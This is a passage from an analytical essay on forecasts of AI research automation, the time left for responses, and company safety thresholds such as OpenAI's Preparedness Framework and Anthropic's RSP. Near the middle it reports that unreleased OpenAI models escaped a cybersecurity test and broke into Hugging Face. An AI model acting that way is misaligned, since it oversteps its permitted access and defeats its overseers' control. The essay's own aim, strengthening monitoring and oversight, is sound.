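Yet capabilities had been behind the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons at 80% success are more than 110 times as long as those that OpenAI and Google have measured on their own staff's work, a gap of nearly seven doublings, or two years at 3.6 months each. The two findings can both be right if moderately capable AI speeds up research more than the scenario assumed,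 as Davidson concluded from METR's report. They would also be consistent if METR's 80% figure, which outsiders can't check, is too high.

Lifland and colleagues measured the time left to a milestone they call the superhuman AI researcher. A company has reached it when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. They gave several estimates, all assuming that nobody deliberately slows down:

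| Method | Estimated date | Months after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | 3 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 | 8 or 10 |
| Extrapolation of the speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 | 8 or 13 |
| Extrapolation of the automated share of Anthropic's research | Late 2027 | About 12 |
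| Extrapolation of staff's self-reported speed-ups | Mid-2028 | About 19 |

All the forecasters thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

METR dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025, 13 months before the alarm. If the first row is right, about four fifths of the time between the start of the acceleration and the milestone had passed by the time of the alarm.

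The three-month figure is the weakest of the five. The group got it by running its existing model many times and discarding every run that didn't match METR's November estimate, which was more than 96% of runs with Kokotajlo's settings. This works well if the model was right and the world followed one of its less likely paths, but if the model was wrong, the remaining runs may match the estimate for the wrong reasons. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

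In the filtered runs, AI also has more research judgement than the tests support. In the median run, it already matches a median researcher's judgement by September 2026, which is partly why the milestone comes so soon. In METR's November tasks, however, models did badly at designing evaluations.

By contrast, the slower methods, which extrapolate research judgement, automated tasks and self-reported speed-ups, leave out any further acceleration from automation. If the loop keeps strengthening, their dates are too late, as are those of a monitor who projects from the latest doubling. Self-reports probably overstate the speed-up, which biases the date in the last row towards being too early.

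The alarm could also have come earlier. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and that its staff had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. He was surprised that METR's report surprised so many people. Their reaction fits Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms, since the report was a signal that everyone else had heard too.

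### Why a milder reading in May lengthens the wait

Lifland and colleagues also ran the filter with a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. This moved the predicted dates later, because with the November figure fixed at 1.7, a higher figure in May leaves less growth between the two months. Most runs selected on November alone had climbed to 1.7 more steeply, and steeper runs reach the milestone sooner.

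A simplified version of the August method shows how strong the effect can be. AI adds 0.2 to the pace at a 1.2-fold speed-up and 0.7 at a 1.7-fold speed-up. The simplified version assumes that this added part keeps doubling as fast as it did over those six months, and it uses a fivefold speed-up as an arbitrary stand-in for the milestone.

| Speed-up in May | Doubling time of the part AI adds, in months | Months from November to a fivefold speed-up |
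|---|---|---|
| 1.05× | 1.6 | 4 |
| 1.1× | 2.1 | 5 |
| 1.2× | 3.3 | 8 |
| 1.3× | 4.9 | 12 |

An error of 0.1 in the May figure would change the estimate from eight months to five or twelve. Nobody has measured the speed-up nearly that precisely; METR's own range for the overall pace is 1.3 to 3.

The November figure matters just as much. Tadepalli credits AI with less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. Even if AI accounted for half of the extra pace, the speed-up due to AI would be only 1.45-fold. With a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the same calculation would then put the fivefold speed-up 16 months away, twice as long as before.

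### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in objecting to the 1.7 figure in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, and had shown that AI would account for most of the speed-up if it made each researcher seven times as fast. But in the model behind that calculation, a company with such a gain would rather lose either 98% of its researchers or 91% of its compute for experiments than give up frontier AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either comparison.

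OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, those answers imply that each researcher works about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is about 1.1 times as fast. This would put AI's contribution below the 1.2 assumed for May and remove the acceleration in the last table. But the comparison is with GPT-5.2 rather than no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already adding. Tadepalli also expects the true speed-up to be slightly higher than 1.1.

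Tadepalli's other objection is that METR's evidence concerns AI research, while the alarm was meant to warn of AI that beats experts in every field. Getting from automated AI research to that point may require data from outside AI research, which automated researchers can't produce by reasoning alone. The AI Futures Model treats that step as one more research milestone, and METR's report has no evidence on whether it is.

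Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about the feedback loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from 27 November, Erdil gave around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

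Erdil's main reason is that an explosion needs better AI to keep extracting more progress from a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed pool of real-world data. Those gains would have to continue over many orders of magnitude, and he thinks the existing evidence doesn't justify much confidence that they would. Davidson and Houlden's simulation depends too much on guesswork to settle the matter. METR's finding doesn't settle it either, because Anthropic's compute was growing while its progress sped up.

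Erdil's forecasts have also moved earlier. In a previous interview with Patel, he thought AI with general human abilities was about three decades off. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for the year when American economic growth passes 5% as 2055 to 2060. His reasons were that AI had made slow progress on acting independently, common sense and routine physical work, and that evolution suggested some of these abilities are very complex. The milestones differ, so the size of the shift to 2040 is hard to measure exactly. But he now expects AI in 2027 that can beat any game on the video-game store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would weaken part of his earlier case.

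Ord also doubts that automated research will cause an explosion. As *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains, today's research loop has thousands of researchers and AI systems working together, with AI taking over coding and simple experiments first. If coding isn't the bottleneck, automating it speeds up research less than a chart of coding ability suggests. The harder parts are choosing which experiments to run and spotting the important conceptual problems.

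Christiano expected a slow takeoff in 2018 but is now near the fast end of the range. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the superhuman AI researcher is slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

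### Using a forecast as a warning

The forecasts differ less than their headline dates do. A safeguard that takes two years to put in place, and has to be ready before AI surpasses every human expert, would have about a 20% chance of coming too late by Erdil's estimate and more than a 50% chance by Kokotajlo's. Even with Erdil's median of 2040, that 20% is far more risk than engineers would accept for a dam or an aircraft. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between them wasn't huge and that the world needs a plan in either case.

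A median is therefore a poor deadline. Half of the probability lies before it, and a protective measure has to be ready for those earlier dates. The 80% interval in the first *AI 2027* forecast started in 2025, the year of publication, and a planner who remembered only "2027" would have missed that.

The time left before a forecast date can also shrink much faster than time passes. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, which left about 28 months. Three months later he expected it in 2027, at most 14 months away. A safeguard that takes 18 months would have been ready with ten months to spare if work had started in August and the August forecast had held, but it would be at least four months late if work started in November and the new forecast was right.

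Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they had predicted within six months generally took 6 to 18 months. These errors give some support for leaning towards earlier dates, but progress sped up during those 18 months, which would make almost any cautious forecaster look slow. Leaning towards earlier dates would do badly if the speed-up fades.

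Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the November revisions rest on one source. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report influenced them more than anything else, and Davidson and Cotra also worked from it. If METR's 80% figure is wrong, the error affects all of their forecasts. Two forecasters who start from separate evidence, such as research automation at OpenAI and time horizons on long tasks, would give a planner more information than five who start from the same report.

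Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year. Ord likewise wants work that holds up whether general AI arrives next year or after 2040. Planning for such a range is harder than planning for one date, since a burdensome emergency measure may have to last for years. The fastest forecasts will be tested by the middle of 2027, but if they are correct, waiting for that test would use up all the time the alarm gave.

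## Fitting the response into a shrinking window

A few months of warning is long enough for some protective measures but too short for others. In the ten-doubling example, evaluators whose scores are typically off by 0.6 doublings confirm the bend only about two months before AI reaches the dangerous level. Lifland and colleagues' estimates of the time left after the November alarm range from 3 to 19 months. Past responses to AI risk have taken from weeks to more than four years.

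### How long responses have taken

Stopping a model is the quick part of the response. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI set out safeguards for models in research, in internal use and after release. According to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

Deciding that a model is dangerous enough to stop takes far longer. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 25 July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that several experts thought the models had reached the level OpenAI defines as critical, at which it had promised to pause development until it had better controls. By mid-August, OpenAI had announced that it couldn't rule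 out critical hacking abilities in a model called Astra. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that it had given no date for restarting its largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating on 1 September.

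OpenAI took more than five weeks to confirm what outsiders already suspected. It took nearly four months to publish the full set of safeguards, although some were running by August.

Holding back a finished model is simpler, because one company can do it alone. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it fell short in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay lasted a month or two. But the feedback loop depends on the models a company uses internally, and cancelling a release doesn't stop the company's researchers from using the model.

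An outside assessment takes about three months. METR published its assessment of Anthropic 12 weeks after starting work there at Anthropic's invitation.

Laws can take a year or more to come into force. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, was introduced in January 2025. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, the governor signed it on 29 September and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Legislators had already worked on an earlier bill, SB 1047, which was introduced in February 2024 and vetoed by the governor. Counting from that bill, the process took 23 months.

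The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT came out during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, 51 months after the proposal.

Work on an international agreement has hardly begun. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. If leaders sign it at the end of the presidency, agreement will have taken about a year, and governments would still have to carry it out. Kokotajlo expects the superhuman AI researcher within that year.

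Fixed procedures take up some of this time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that American regulators met to consider emergency approval of a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice. In the 24% case, the ninth doubling takes less than 15 days.

### When a response has to start

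Li and colleagues give a rule for when to start a response. In their random model, the time left until the singularity, measured in current doubling times, always has the same probability distribution, whatever has happened before. If each improvement doubles capability, the average time left is 4.22 doubling times, and there is a 95% chance that at least 2.148 remain. A response that takes Δ months, and must be ready with 95% probability, therefore has to start while

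*m* ≥ Δ / 2.148

where *m* is the current expected doubling time. For a twelve-month response, *m* has to be at least 5.59 months. Someone content to finish on time only on average could wait until it had fallen to 2.8 months.

The rule gives a doubling time instead of a date because the forecast date keeps moving. In a run simulated by Li and colleagues, the forecast date of the singularity jumps earlier whenever an improvement arrives and drifts later while researchers wait for the next one. A response planned for a particular month could start far too late if several improvements came quickly, whereas one planned for a doubling time of 5.6 months has the same 95% chance of success whenever that moment comes.

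Their calculations begin with fully automated research and a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already below 5.59 months. That leaves at least 9.7 months with 95% probability, so a year-long response would have to start more than two months before full automation. Anyone who waited for proof of acceleration would miss that start date by more than two months.

The rule can be applied to the responses that people have actually carried out:

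| Response | Time taken (months) | Doubling time at which it must start (months) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| SB 53, from introduction to force | 12 | 5.6 |
| SB 53, counting the vetoed bill | 23 | 10.7 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to force | 39 | 18 |

These figures assume that each improvement doubles capability. Based on Li and colleagues' distributions for other step sizes, the latest start for a twelve-month response comes when the doubling time is about 3.5 months if each improvement adds 1%, 4.0 months if it adds 10%, and 7.8 months if it multiplies capability by ten. Larger steps require an earlier start because a few lucky breakthroughs can use up most of the time. The rule slightly overstates the time available because it counts down to the singularity, and the dangerous level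 comes first. It also assumes that the planner knows the growth exponent exactly, which nobody does.

METR's 3.6-month doubling time doesn't show that a year-long response is already too late, because this rule uses a different kind of doubling time. The 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use is how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed to train an AI system to a given standard. METR measures task length, which also grows because developers use more compute, whereas the model holds compute fixed.

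The answer therefore depends on how many software doublings correspond to one time-horizon doubling, which is unknown. If it is one, a time-horizon doubling time of 3.6 months leaves a 95% chance of having at least 7.7 months. If it is two, the figure is 3.9 months, and if it is half, 15.5 months. Only in the last case would a year-long response have at least a 95% chance of being in time. The rule also applies only if AI already does all the research and *r* is above 1.

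### Triggers that wait for speed

AI companies have written their own alarms, and two of the most important depend on how fast progress is going. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has two criteria for a critical level of AI self-improvement, and either is enough. One is an AI research scientist better than any human. The other, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, has two parts:

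- AI brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks.
- The faster pace lasts for several months.

At the critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The company began rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

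Under the 1/*k* rule, a fivefold speed-up cuts the time to the singularity to a fifth of the original. The table applies this to the ten-doubling example, with "several months" set to three months.

| Speed-up since the acceleration began | Months left, 24% case | Months left after three months' wait | Months left, 10% case | Months left after three months' wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
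| Fivefold | 2.0 | Already past | Never reached in time | – |

In the 24% case, the dangerous level arrives a month before the fivefold pace has lasted long enough to count. In the 10% case, progress has sped up only 2.9-fold by the time the dangerous level arrives, so the trigger never goes off. OpenAI's choice of 2024 as its baseline helps somewhat. If the pace had already doubled since 2024 for other reasons when the acceleration began, a further 2.5-fold speed-up would be enough to reach the fivefold pace. In the 24% case, that would happen 5.1 months before the dangerous level arrives, leaving 2.1 months once the pace had lasted long enough to count.

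The post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months", and that it judges this threshold without outside evaluators. The post proposes halting development when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. A threshold on the level of capability has an advantage over one on the speed of progress, because nobody has to agree on a baseline or wait to see whether the speed lasts.

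If two months is about 330 working hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon is 4.4 doublings away from a two-month horizon. Those doublings take 16 months at a constant 3.6 months each, or 10.5 months if the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 24% less time than the one before. But evaluators would have to measure horizons 20 times the 16 hours at which METR stopped trusting its earlier task set.

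Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a lower threshold, in the version that took effect in July. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it crossed if two things are true:

- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
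- Automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

The words "expects" and "plausibly" allow Anthropic to act before it has proof, which gives it several more months if doubling times are getting shorter. But in an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified what has to double, and chose the reading under which the threshold is reached later. Some readers had thought that doubling researchers' productivity would be enough, but on Cotra's assumptions, that would speed up overall progress only 1.2-fold.

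Anthropic's trigger goes off earlier than OpenAI's, but Anthropic has promised less when it does. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recalls that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put protections in place before the next level of capability. In the current policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. Otherwise it remains free to pause but doesn't have to. What it does promise is information:

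- a risk report every three to six months
- an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks
- an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on a model past the threshold, with 30 days for the reviewers to comment

If a model crossed the threshold just after one report, the next full report could be six months away, and the outside review would take another five weeks. In the 24% case, a twofold speed-up leaves 6.6 months.

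In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It was reassured mainly by evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research.

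Three months without trouble is good evidence when models improve slowly, but reviewers who must decide within three months can't wait for it. They would have to rely on what the company could show them at the time, and in this case METR thought that wasn't enough.

### What an earlier alarm would cost

Evaluators could raise the alarm on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms, but in the 10% case this adds only about two months of warning. A CUSUM monitor that allows one false alarm every five years raises the alarm at about month 14, which gives about nine months of warning. Allowing ten times as many, or one every six months, brings the alarm forward to about month 12 and gives about eleven months of warning.

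Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the alarm triggers. If it triggers a one-month pause, a company with a false alarm every six months loses two months of progress a year. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% more compute, which is a lot to use on a suspicion. An alarm that only requires a company to answer questions is a small burden, so it could go off often. But people may stop taking frequent alarms seriously, and Yudkowsky worried that they would ignore even the real one.

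A better test schedule would take fewer resources. Anthropic publishes its reports on a calendar schedule, and under its first policy it ran its tests on one too. In the 24% case, tests every three months would show 3.3 doublings by month 9 and 5.8 by month 12, and the next test would come after AI had reached the dangerous level. Testing after every doubling would give nine readings before that level, five of them after month 11.

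The tests would be hard to finish on time, since the last interval is about ten days and METR needs one to two weeks per model. Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and responded by extending the interval to six months so that its staff wouldn't have to rush. That was reasonable when progress was steady, but if doubling times are shrinking, the interval has to get shorter as the models improve.

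Anthropic's first policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model still had room to scale up sixfold. The company later admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. Even a reliable buffer would last less time as progress sped up. A sixfold increase is 2.6 doublings, which take 7.6 months at the start of the 24% case and two months after five doublings.

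Mandatory reporting would shorten the detection delay by giving governments the evidence companies already have. Chan and colleagues find that existing rules either don't adequately cover AI used for research inside a company or don't specify which indicators to report. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, but meeting those rules doesn't fill this gap. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report, in a standard form, indicators such as AI's share of research.

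They also suggest placing auditors permanently inside companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. This could save more time than written reports, since resident auditors wouldn't have to negotiate access and learn a company's systems after the alarm. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared measurements and incident reporting. But reporting can't add to the time the acceleration leaves. In Li and colleagues' most favourable case, an observer who sees every improvement has only about nine months before the tenth doubling.

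### Preparing before the alarm

Most of the time needed to respond with a law goes on drafting, negotiating and voting, and legislators can do this before they know whether they will need the law. A law that came into effect when a company crossed a defined threshold would take weeks to activate, instead of a year to pass. Chan and colleagues argue that preparations must come first and that governments should activate them as evidence arrives. They propose emergency plans, war games and agreed procedures for pausing particular AI research workloads in data centres. OpenAI can stop a model in 35 seconds only because its engineers built the switch in advance.

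Powers prepared in advance can be misused. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. A power that takes effect automatically also leaves less time to notice misuse.

Some preparations are useful whether or not an explosion comes. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, responded by proposing 23 measures, chosen partly because they would help even if the danger proved small. They include better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre.

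IFP is cautious in its claims about the danger, noting that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August. METR's assessment has since strengthened the evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic, but IFP's reason for choosing low-regret measures still holds.

How much preparation helps also depends on the threat. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can speed up both attack and defence in cybersecurity, so defenders may keep pace. Biological defences are slower because, even if AI designs a vaccine quickly, people still have to manufacture it and give it to one person at a time. For such threats, starting to prepare after any alarm may be too late, so stockpiles and factories have to exist beforehand.

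### Limiting the pace itself

Unlike the other remedies, a limit on the pace of progress would lengthen the time available for a response. Chan and colleagues list limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period as an option for governments. In the 24% case, the last five doublings take 2.9 months. If companies could complete no more than one doubling every three months, those five would take 15 months, enough time for a law on SB 53's timetable.

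Li and colleagues consider a less direct way to slow down, in which a company moves part of its automated workforce from improving AI to other work, such as safety research. Diverting a constant share postpones the singularity but doesn't prevent it. If the company diverts half throughout, every waiting time is multiplied by 2^λ. With λ at 1.40, AI in the 24% case reaches the dangerous level in month 37 instead of month 14. With λ at 0.6, the wait is only about 1.5 times as long.

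A company could keep progress exponential by diverting a larger share of its workforce away from improving AI as capability grows. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, that share would be 47% when AI is ten times as capable as today and 85% when it is a thousand times as capable. Forecasts from the trend line would then be right again. But few companies would choose to divert 85% of their researchers while competitors did not.

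Slower progress doesn't guarantee safety either. Li and colleagues give an example in which capability grows only exponentially and the diverted share rises towards 100%, yet the ability to oversee AI falls further and further behind capability. In their model, oversight keeps up only if oversight research responds strongly enough to extra labour and doesn't become harder too quickly. They suggest measuring those two quantities as well as the size of the safety budget.

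OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that he hoped for a slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The company later proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could raise after showing that their safeguards work (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The proposal would measure progress partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Unlike the time horizon, perplexity doesn't run out of test tasks, but a given improvement in it need not mean the same increase in danger. The proposal also leaves the first limit undefined.

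OpenAI argues that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and Anthropic gives the same reason for dropping its unconditional pause. A binding limit therefore needs several companies, and eventually several countries, to accept it and be able to check that the others comply.

IFP wants the United States to start building the tools for such checks, including test sites for monitoring hardware and a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify. It also proposes that the United States and China prepare verification measures together. If governments waited for an alarm, they would have to invent the monitoring equipment, install it and negotiate its use within the same few months.
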